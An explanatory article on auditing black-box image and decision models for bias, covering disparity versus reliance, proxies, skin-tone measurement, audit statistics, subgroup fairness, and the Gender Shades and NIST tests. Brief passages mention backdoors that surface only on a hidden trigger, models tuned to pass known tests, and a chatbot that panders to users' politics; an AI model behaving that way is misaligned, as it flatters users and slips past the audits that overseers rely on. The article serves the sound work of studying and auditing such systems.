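# Bias and discrimination hidden in black-box models

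## What a black-box model is, and what it means to rely on a protected attribute

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings are secret, too complex to follow, or both. Most modern systems for recognising faces and classifying images are black boxes. The law in many countries forbids basing certain decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, on characteristics like race and sex. When nobody outside the developer can see how a model reaches its outputs, it is hard to establish whether those outputs depend on such a characteristic.

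In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems that guess people's sex from photographs made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on any other group. The error counts don't show whether the systems depend on skin tone. Skin colour itself may cause the errors. But perhaps the photographs of these women were darker or blurrier than the rest, or the women had shorter hair and the systems use hair length to guess sex. Hair length would then be a confounder, a feature that varies together with the protected attribute and may be the real cause of the errors.

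### Why the box is closed, and how far an auditor can open it

Black-box models are opaque partly for commercial reasons. A company that sells face matching lets customers submit photographs and receive scores, but keeps the model, the training photographs and its test results private. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list trade secrets, privacy and security among the interests that limit what an outside auditor can see.

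The rest of the opacity comes from how developers build these models. Nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training examples, and no single weight has a meaning that anyone could look up. An image passes through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results (the model's internal activity) are also long lists of numbers. A court can order a company to disclose its weights, but the model would still be just as complex.

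How much an auditor can learn depends on the access the developer grants. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort it roughly as follows:

- With query access, the auditor may submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- With inside access, the auditor may also examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model to see how it changes. This makes it possible to use an internal probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activity to test what information it contains.
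- With access to data and documents, the auditor sees the training data, source code, design records and the developer's own test results.

Access can also be partial, as when an interface returns the model's probabilities along with its answers. One level of access does not necessarily include another, since an auditor may have all of a model's weights without knowing which photographs it was trained on.

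Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least query access, because queries work on any design, expose no trade secrets, and yield evidence that clearly comes from the system being tested. They concede that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues think query access is too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased.

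### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that certain decisions must not depend on, whether for legal or ethical reasons. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine, including these three as well as disability, religion and sexual orientation. The Act defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, so a decision based on skin colour falls under race. Another section covers less favourable treatment because of two characteristics combined, which would fit the darker-skinned women in the example, but it was still not in force in April 2026.

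A proxy is an input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. In a segregated city, postcodes are closely related to race, so a lender who deletes the race column but keeps the postcode still has information about race in the data. The problem is worse with photographs, because there is no race column to delete and the pixels that identify a face also show its colour, apparent age and other attributes.

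### Disparity, encoding and reliance

Disparity, encoding and reliance are easy to confuse. Disparity is a difference between groups in a model's error rates or outputs, whatever its cause. A model encodes a protected attribute if someone with inside access could infer group membership from its internal state, whether or not the model uses that information. A model relies on the attribute if its output would change when the attribute, or what the model infers about it, changed and everything else stayed fixed.

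Each can occur without the others, though the clearest examples are slightly artificial. Disparity can occur alone in a defective screening program that outputs "healthy" for every X-ray. If 10% of the men and 5% of the women in a hospital have the disease, the program is wrong about men twice as often as women. But nothing inside it varies from patient to patient, so it cannot encode sex or rely on it.

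A model can encode a protected attribute without relying on it. Imagine a network that grades photographs of moles. An internal probe can tell men's photographs from women's, perhaps through traces of body hair, but the last layer multiplies those signals by zero, so they don't affect the grade. The network also makes errors equally often for both sexes.

A model can rely on a protected attribute without producing any disparity between groups. Suppose a lender's program approves women whose application number is odd and men whose number is even. Changing any applicant's sex would flip the decision, so the reliance could hardly be stronger. Yet both sexes get loans at the same rate and suffer the same share of wrong decisions. The program computes only a yes or a no, which gives no clue to the applicant's sex.

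Encoding and reliance are harder to separate in image models. A network that works from pixels and relies on skin tone must carry some trace of it from layer to layer, so we would expect an image model that relies on an attribute to encode it too. But a model can encode an attribute without relying on it, as the mole example shows.

### The same ideas as formulas

A disaggregated test reports accuracy separately for each group and combination of groups. For a group *g*, the error rate is

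$$\text{Err}_g = \frac{\text{wrong outputs for members of } g}{\text{all outputs for members of } g}$$

To compare groups A and B, a tester can take the difference between their error rates, $\text{Err}_A - \text{Err}_B$, or the ratio, $\text{Err}_A / \text{Err}_B$. The choice affects how a result sounds. With error rates of 10% and 1%, the difference is nine percentage points and the ratio is ten. If a new version cuts the rates to 1% and 0.1%, the difference shrinks to 0.9 points while the ratio stays at ten. A vendor can then accurately report that the difference has almost disappeared, while a critic can accurately report that the ratio has not changed.

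Errors also come in two kinds, with different victims. Write FP for false positives (the system reports a match, or raises a flag, where there should be none), FN for false negatives (it misses one that it should report), and TP and TN for the correct positives and negatives. Then

$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}, \qquad \text{FNR}_g = \frac{FN_g}{FN_g + TP_g}$$

The false positive rate is thus how often the system reports a match or raises a flag in cases where it should not. In a police face search, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a false negative means the system misses the person police are looking for. An operator who raises the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports two images as a possible match, gets fewer false positives but more false negatives. Groups can differ in one error rate without differing in another.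 The defective X-ray program has twice the overall error rate for men, but its false negative rate is 100% for both sexes and its false positive rate is zero for both.

Reliance needs a different sort of formula, because it concerns a single case under two conditions. Let *f* be the model, *a* the protected attribute and *x* everything else about the input. The model relies on the attribute if, for some *x*,

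$$f(x, a) \neq f(x, a')$$

where *a′* is another value of the attribute. One such *x* is enough to establish reliance; the share of inputs for which the output changes, or the average change in a score, measures how much of it there is. With a loan form, a tester can simply fill in the other sex. A photograph offers no such box, and the tester has to make a counterfactual image, a copy altered in one attribute with the rest kept as close to fixed as possible. An error rate contains no *a′* at all. It compares different people, who differ in many ways besides the attribute.

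### How researchers measure skin tone

Either kind of test needs a way to say how dark a face is, and the three usual measures have serious faults.

Thomas Fitzpatrick's skin types come from dermatology. The 1975 version had four types and helped doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*). Two types for darker skin followed in 1988. The types describe how skin reacts to sun, and range from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and never burns. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) cites a study in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group. Computer scientists nonetheless adopted the scale as a measure of colour and had people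 assign types from photographs.

Howard and colleagues tested how well skin type tracks skin colour. They asked 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 White, for their skin type and measured the lightness of their faces with a colormeter, a handheld instrument that supplies its own light. Skin type accounted for 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while race alone, recorded as Black or White, accounted for 72%. Within each racial group, lightness barely changed from one skin type to the next, which makes skin type a poor measure of skin colour.

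The Monk scale has ten tones, shown as colour samples. Google released it in 2022 after working with the sociologist Ellis Monk to cover a broader range of people, according to *Skin Deep* (2023). It has finer steps than Fitzpatrick's scale and was designed to describe colour, but people still have to judge which tone matches. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 1,000 people from photographs. Two annotators picked exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. That is enough agreement to sort faces into light, medium and dark, but not to support claims about the difference between tone 5 and tone 6.

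Random disagreement between raters is a smaller problem than systematic error, because it tends to average out. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) found a systematic error in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, which compared 1,523 raters' judgements of photographs of eight people with colormeter readings. At equal measured lightness, raters of every racial group placed Black subjects about two steps darker than White subjects on the Monk scale. The study used only eight faces, and the team was promoting its own scale. However, the same gap appeared on that scale too, so Monk's choice of colours is unlikely to be the cause, and people's ratings seem to depend partly on the race they perceive.

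The individual typology angle, or ITA, dispenses with raters. A program takes the average colour of the skin pixels and expresses it in CIELAB, a colour system with one number for lightness (L\*), one for the position between green and red (a\*) and one for the position between blue and yellow (b\*). Then

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Higher angles mean lighter skin. A face with L\* of 65 and b\* of 15 has an ITA of 45°. *True to Tone?* (2026) gives the standard cut-offs as 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30°, which put this face in the second lightest of six classes. The cut-offs are conventions. *TrustSkin* (2025) used three groups and counted everything below 30° as dark, so a face at 29° is in the lighter half of the six-class scheme but in the darkest group of the three-group one. Cook and colleagues also object that the formula ignores a\*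 and that the reference value of 50 has no theoretical support.

Lighting does more harm than either. If a dimmer exposure alone lowers L\* in the example from 65 to 55, the ITA drops to about 18° and the same person moves down two classes. Howard and colleagues compared photographs taken at a single test facility under ordinary office lighting, but on different days and with different cameras. One person's measured lightness varied by 38 or 39 units on average, three times the 13-unit difference between the averages for the Black and White groups. With one camera, a grey background and a correction for background brightness, image lightness agreed closely with the colormeter (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.45 for the mixed photographs). Photographs taken under controlled conditions can therefore give a sound measure of skin tone, but photographs collected from the web are unlikely to.

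### Why skin tone cannot stand in for race

Skin tone is a physical property, while race is a social category whose boundaries shift between countries and over time, and ethnicity concerns shared ancestry and culture. People use the terms interchangeably because they overlap, but one Black volunteer and one White volunteer in Cook's photographs had skin of nearly the same lightness. *FACET* (2023), which presents an image-model test set with Monk-scale labels, warns against treating perceived skin tone as a proxy for race or ethnicity.

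Confusing race with skin tone can lead to a wrong answer about the cause of a disparity. In a simulation, Howard and colleagues generated face-matching scores that depended on gender, age and skin lightness measured by a colormeter, but not on race. They then ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to select the factors that explained the scores. With the colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of runs and wrongly selected race in 16.5%. With lightness estimated from the mixed photographs, it selected race in 99.6% of runs and lightness in only 29.2%, because the estimates were so noisy that race was a better indicator of skin tone.

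Studies of real disparities have reached different conclusions about the role of skin tone. Howard and colleagues cite one in which African-American subjects had more false matches than White subjects, and skin tone did not explain the difference. In another, African-American subjects had more missed matches, and poor images of people with darker skin explained this better than race did. But the first study estimated skin tone from the same photographs used for matching, so the simulation gives some reason to doubt its finding about skin tone.

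### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in American usage, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and lacks an adequate justification. Under the Equality Act 2010, whoever applies the rule must show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A direct claim therefore depends on something close to reliance on the attribute, while an indirect claim starts from a disparity and can succeed even if nobody learns how the model works.

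That second route has narrowed in the United States. Under the traditional test in employment cases, the claimant shows a significant statistical disparity caused by a specific policy, the employer answers with a legitimate business purpose, and the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines behind this test unconstitutional, saying they allow liability for effects alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has issued a rule dropping disparate impact from its enforcement of credit law (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The Supreme Court is due to review the role of evidence of disparate impact in a school admissions case, according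 to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. At an agency that has given up disparate impact, a table of error rates by group is no longer enough to make a case. A complainant there needs evidence of intent or of reliance on the protected attribute, which is much harder to get from a black-box model.

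## Why testing outputs cannot rule out reliance on a protected attribute

An output test can prove that a model relies on a protected attribute, but not that it doesn't. If a tester changes only the sex on a loan application and the decision changes, the two results prove that the model relies on sex. If the decision stays the same, the result covers only that application, and changing the sex might still change the decision for an applicant with a different income or job. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box model unless the auditor adds assumptions about how it behaves on untested inputs.

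Nobody can test a model on every possible input. There are about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would produce, but there are still far too many possible photographs of faces to test.

This objection is weak on its own because it applies to every test. Doctors, for example, prescribe medicines that nobody has tried on every patient. There are more specific reasons to expect problems in practice, some much stronger than others.

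### Deleting the attribute does not remove it

A model that never receives race or sex may still receive proxies for them, so the absence of those inputs does not rule out discrimination, as developers sometimes claim it does. Even weak proxies can be enough. Suppose two groups are the same size and a model has several independent clues to group membership, each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 11 clues is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Real clues overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly as they are combined, but a model with thousands of inputs can do without any single strong proxy. Developers don't have to program the model to look for race, because training keeps whatever improves the predictions. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) warn that a model without race among its inputs may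 still be using a correlated proxy.

American health systems use a commercial program that excluded race from its inputs to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the extra care.

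At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

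The gap arose because the developers had trained the program to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they face more obstacles to getting care. An auditor who compared the scores with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

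To check this explanation, the researchers trained their own models to predict different targets, again without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on its own data for 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost then reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

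The study shows that a model can produce a large racial disparity without receiving race as an input, but it does not show that the model relied on race in the strict sense. The program may have inferred race from the claims, or it may have learned that people with low medical spending one year tend to have low spending the next. Either would produce the same gap, and the study did not try to distinguish them. The proxy argument therefore shows that withholding race from a model does not guarantee that it won't discriminate, but it is not evidence that a particular model infers race.

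Deleting the protected attribute can make a model's predictions more biased. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that uses teachers' recommendation letters to predict students' grades. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students than their work deserves, a model that receives race can learn that those letters understate how well the students will do and correct for it, which a model without race cannot do. So an auditor who shows that a model relies on race has not shown that it harms anyone, though the reliance may still be illegal.

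### Different causes can produce the same gap

Suppose a test of a system that guesses people's sex includes 100 darker-skinned and 100 lighter-skinned women. Ninety of the darker-skinned women have short hair, compared with ten of the lighter-skinned women. Model H ignores skin tone, but it gets 30% of the short-haired women in each group wrong and makes no other mistakes. It therefore makes 27 errors on the darker-skinned women and three on the lighter-skinned women, for error rates of 27% and 3%.

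A second model, S, ignores hair. It gets 27% of darker-skinned women wrong and 3% of lighter-skinned women, whatever their hairstyle. A disaggregated test by skin tone gives the same figures for both models. To tell them apart, the tester has to split the results by hair length as well:

| Group | Errors per 100 women, model H | Errors per 100 women, model S |
|---|---|---|
| Darker skin, short hair | 30 | 27 |
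| Darker skin, long hair | 0 | 27 |
| Lighter skin, short hair | 30 | 3 |
| Lighter skin, long hair | 0 | 3 |

The groups that help tell the two models apart are darker-skinned women with long hair and lighter-skinned women with short hair, and the original test has only ten of each. Model S would make no mistakes on ten darker-skinned, long-haired women about 4% of the time, and would then look like model H. If the tester adds 100 women to each group, the two models become almost impossible to confuse. H would make no errors on the new darker-skinned, long-haired women and about 30 on the new lighter-skinned, short-haired women, while S would make about 27 errors on the first group and about three on the second.

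This works because the tester already suspected hair. If the photographs of darker-skinned women were also underexposed, the tester would have to split the results by exposure too, and every further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. The tester cannot separate out a feature that nobody recorded. Altering the hair or skin in a photograph avoids some of this work, because the tester doesn't have to find people with the right combination of features.

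When a model is used to make decisions about people, a gap between groups can have many possible causes. Kleinberg and colleagues list the outcome that developers chose to predict, the inputs they collected and the way they trained the model, including the examples they used. A gap can also reflect real differences between groups, such as unequal schooling, that would show up in any accurate forecast. In the health program, the choice of outcome caused the gap, but the researchers could establish this only because they had the inputs, the scores and the target. Obermeyer and colleagues write that outsiders without such material can only guess at the mechanism.

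Model H's ninefold disparity may still support a claim of indirect discrimination, even though the model ignores skin tone. Confounders can also hide a model's reliance on skin tone. If the darker-skinned women in a test had sharper photographs, a model that handles dark skin badly might have the same error rate for both groups.

### How many tests it takes to show that errors are rare

Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. If a model's true error rate for a group is *p*, its chance of making no mistakes in *n* independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, statisticians conventionally set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

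$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 tests without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, or about 4,700 if one of them finds a mistake. A rate of 0.1% can matter, since a system that handles a million people a year would make 1,000 errors at that rate.

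These figures apply to each subgroup separately. A thousand correct results for lighter-skinned men do not show how well the model works for darker-skinned women. The tests must also be independent and resemble the cases the model will be used on. Thirty photographs of each of 100 people do not count as 3,000 independent tests, because a model that gets one photograph of a person wrong will probably get others of that person wrong too.

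By the same arithmetic, an audit that reports "no significant evidence of bias" does not show that a tool is fair. Cen and Alur use New York City's Local Law 144 as an example. Since 2023 it has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit statistically significant, but they don't specify which assumption the auditor should start from. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair, the audit can overturn that presumption but cannot confirm it. An employer then has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because a small sample is unlikely to reveal a problem.

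Cen and Alur suggest that an auditor could instead presume that the tool breaks the rule until the evidence shows otherwise. The employer would then want to supply more data. A vendor that promises an error rate below 0.1% in every group would have to produce about 3,000 tests without a mistake for each group. Sample size is therefore a serious obstacle, but money and effort can overcome it for a handful of groups.

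### Why nobody can check every subgroup

Testing a handful of groups may not be enough. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that accepts all Black men and all White women and rejects everyone else. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race. Separate reports on race and sex would show equal acceptance rates, although the model rejects every Black woman. This is called fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

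Looking at race and sex together exposes the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute added, so *d* attributes give $2^d$ combinations. Even if each of the nine characteristics in Britain's Equality Act had only two values, there would be 512 combinations, and at 3,000 tests each an auditor would need about 1.5 million tests. With 18 attributes, the number Kearns and colleagues used in an experiment, there are 262,144 combinations. Testing them all this way would take about 786 million people, more than twice the population of the United States.

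Kearns and colleagues avoid such numbers by giving small groups less weight. For each group *g* they multiply its share of the population by the difference between its acceptance rate and everyone's:

$$\text{violation}_g = \text{share}_g \times \left|\text{rate}_g - \text{rate}_{\text{all}}\right|$$

Auditors can measure a group's violation by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its acceptance rate and the average. They can do the same with false positive rates. A model passes if no group's violation exceeds a chosen limit. The amount of data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of combinations doubles with each one. But small minorities lose much of their protection. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below average, its violation is 0.005. A group that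 makes up half the population would have the same violation with a difference of one point.

With enough data, the remaining difficulty is finding the worst-treated group. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a program must use labelled examples to find a rule from a fixed family that predicts the labels slightly better than chance, if the family contains one.

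The link is easiest to see for a model that accepts half of all applicants. Its decisions are the labels, and the applicants' protected attributes are the inputs. If the model accepts 70% of older White men, knowing that an applicant belongs to that group helps predict the decision. Conversely, a rule that uses these attributes to predict the decisions better than chance identifies a group whose acceptance rate differs from the average. A fast method for finding such groups therefore gives a fast method for predicting the decisions, and vice versa.

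Theorists had already shown that, under standard assumptions about computation, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve weak agnostic learning for every dataset, even when the rules are simple combinations such as "Black and female and over 60". No efficient audit can therefore guarantee finding an unfairly treated subgroup whenever one exists.

This result concerns the worst case, and everyday data may be easier. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression methods to search for unfairly treated groups in the Communities and Crime dataset, and trained models with roughly equal false positive rates across the groups defined by its 18 attributes. But such a search may miss a group, so finding none does not prove that none exists. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing stays hard even when the attributes follow a bell curve and each subgroup consists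 of the people for whom a weighted sum of attributes exceeds some threshold. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), most progress has come where the subgroups are few enough to list.

Violations are also common in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes follow-up experiments on models that developers had corrected with standard fairness methods. These models often met the limits for race or sex alone but substantially violated them for combinations.

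The theorem undermines any claim that a model is fair to every subgroup, but an auditor can still check twenty named groups one at a time. The theorem also concerns disparity, not reliance. The lender in the earlier example, who approves women with odd application numbers and men with even ones, relies on sex but would pass a complete audit of every protected subgroup, because the audit would not group applicants by application number, which is not a protected attribute.

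### Untested inputs and other versions

Auditors choose inputs that seem relevant to them, and Casper and colleagues argue that this choice shapes the results. A face system might do well on passport-style portraits and badly on dim stills from a security camera. Some failures are almost impossible to find with inputs chosen this way, such as a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it.

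An auditor who draws test cases at random from real use does not have to guess which inputs matter. The results describe the model's average behaviour in use but provide little information about rare cases. Cen and Alur suggest choosing each query based on earlier answers, which can make a violation easier to detect with the same number of queries.

A developer may also prepare for the test. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the questions can change the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Repeating a test can cause problems even when the developer is honest. Cen and Alur warn that using the same data in successive audits undermines the statistical guarantees, much as students' marks become less informative when the exam never changes.

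The model the auditor tested may also differ from the one in use. A vendor may supply one version for testing and sell another, or update the model the following week. Even if the model is the same, its settings may change. A face-matching system used at a lower match threshold than the one tested will produce more false positives than the audit found. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a harder case in web search and online advertising, where companies retrain their models constantly and may not store enough information to reconstruct what was running at a given moment.

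Most of these problems have practical remedies, such as secret test sets, stored copies of each version and checks on the deployed system. An outside researcher usually cannot arrange any of them without the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues object to query access partly because queries can expose a failure but give little evidence that failures are absent. An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for such evidence directly. In their example, a chatbot might change its answers to suit a user's politics. If no probe could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such pandering than a set of sample conversations. The same reasoning applies to whether a face classifier relies on skin tone. But a probe may fail to find information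 that is present, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for examining a model's internals are still imperfect.

Casper and colleagues argue that giving auditors inside access need not expose trade secrets. Auditors could work at the company's premises or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites under comparable constraints. Casper and colleagues also think a weak audit could be worse than none, because it can persuade the public and regulators to trust a system that nobody has properly examined.

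Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least query access, partly because the alternatives are weak. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the design, the settings and even the random numbers that training starts from. An auditor may therefore find careless work in the training data, the source code or a diagram of the model's structure, but has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves.

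They think how much further access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to establish. New York's law concerns differences in the rates at which a tool selects people, and they see no clear need for more than queries and suitable data to measure those differences. They accept that explaining a particular decision or correcting a fault may require more. The two papers are closer on this point than Casper and colleagues' title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, suggests. Queries can measure disparity well, and the disagreement matters most for claims that a model relies on a protected attribute.

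When the input is a form, an auditor can use queries to put a tight limit on a model's reliance on a recorded attribute, but cannot rule it out. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 loan applications at random, changes the recorded sex on each and finds that no decision changes. By the 3/*n* rule, the recorded sex affects at most about 0.1% of such decisions. This limit does not cover reliance on sex that the model might infer from a first name or a career break. With photographs, an equivalent test depends on how good the counterfactual images are.

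Kleinberg and colleagues compare models with human decision-makers. A hiring manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better than another. An investigator can rerun a model thousands of times with only the applicant's sex changed, which is impossible with a manager. The investigator can also inspect the model's training data and the target it was trained to predict, while a manager's judgement has no equivalent written record. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that discrimination should be easier to prove when a decision involves an algorithm, provided the law requires companies to keep these materials and hand them over. They warn that without such rules, detection could become harder than it is now.

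They also propose a check for deliberate tampering. An outside party trains its own model on the company's data, using the same inputs and target. If the new model predicts much better than the company's, the company may have weakened its own model to disadvantage some group. This would catch crude sabotage, but Cen and Alur's point about training applies here too. Two models can be equally accurate and treat groups differently, so matching the outsider's accuracy does not show that the company's model is fair.

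The health program supports Kleinberg and colleagues' main claim, because it would have been far harder to find out why hundreds of doctors, each using their own judgement, had referred too few Black patients. But when a model works from photographs, the stored training data and target cannot show whether the finished model uses the information about race in the pixels.

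## Accuracy tests of commercial face and image systems, group by group

Most public evidence of bias in commercial face systems comes from tests that measure accuracy separately for each demographic group. Testers can run them with only query access or a copy of the software that they can run but not inspect.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three services that guess a person's sex from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. None of the companies gave accuracy figures on public test sets in its documentation. Such figures would have revealed little about accuracy on darker skin, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one test set and 86.2% of another.

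The researchers built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where most people have dark skin or most have light skin. Annotators labelled each person's sex based on name, title and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on Fitzpatrick skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Fitzpatrick types match measured skin colour poorly, so these labels can support little more than a two-way split.

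The tests took place in April and May 2017 and gave these error rates:

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but between 61% and 72% of each system's errors. (The paper defines its error rates as the share of "female" or "male" guesses that were wrong, but its totals add up only if they are the share of women or men whom the system misclassified.) Chance cannot explain gaps of 20 or 30 percentage points, but the samples are too small to measure rare errors precisely. Microsoft's perfect score on 385 lighter-skinned men, for example, is compatible with a true error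 rate of up to 0.8%.

Photograph quality might explain the differences in error rates between groups. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones, so a system that was less accurate on poor photographs would have made more errors on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and 91 of the 437 members of parliament had lighter skin. Microsoft's system got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes. Face++ got 36.0% of them wrong and IBM 33.1%. None of the systems made a mistake on the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as 10.5%, but that is far below the rates for darker-skinned women.

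This check makes it unlikely that resolution or pose is the main cause of the gap. It does less to rule out exposure, because Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often favour lighter skin. A photographer who used the same settings for every member could still have underexposed the darker faces. They also suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Later experiments suggest that skin tone itself may not cause the gap.

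### What changed after the companies were named

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the updated services for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Kairos, which had responded publicly to the first study, and Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police.

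| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

All three original companies released new versions within about seven months. The systems' overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making the systems less accurate for everyone else. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every system.

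Publicly naming the companies probably contributed to the improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates, and Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, did much worse than Microsoft and Face++. However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017. Their systems may have improved just as fast from a worse start, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the publicity.

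Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% on the same portraits, so the photographs used in 2017 already contained enough information to classify nearly all of these faces correctly. Microsoft, IBM and Kairos all pointed to more varied training data, but they did not publish enough detail for outsiders to separate its effect from that of other changes.

The companies may also have tuned their systems to this kind of test. They did not have the researchers' set of portraits, but the 2018 paper described it in enough detail for IBM to build a replica. On that replica, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Most of the difference seems to arise because IBM counted only guesses that its system made with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every guess.

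### NIST's tests of face matching

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them. A face-matching algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The system then checks that score against its match threshold. Phones and passport gates compare two photographs, while a police search compares one photograph with a whole database.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests face recognition algorithms on a larger scale than outside researchers can. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on government photographs without retraining it. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American police mugshots, photographs from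 visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at border crossings.

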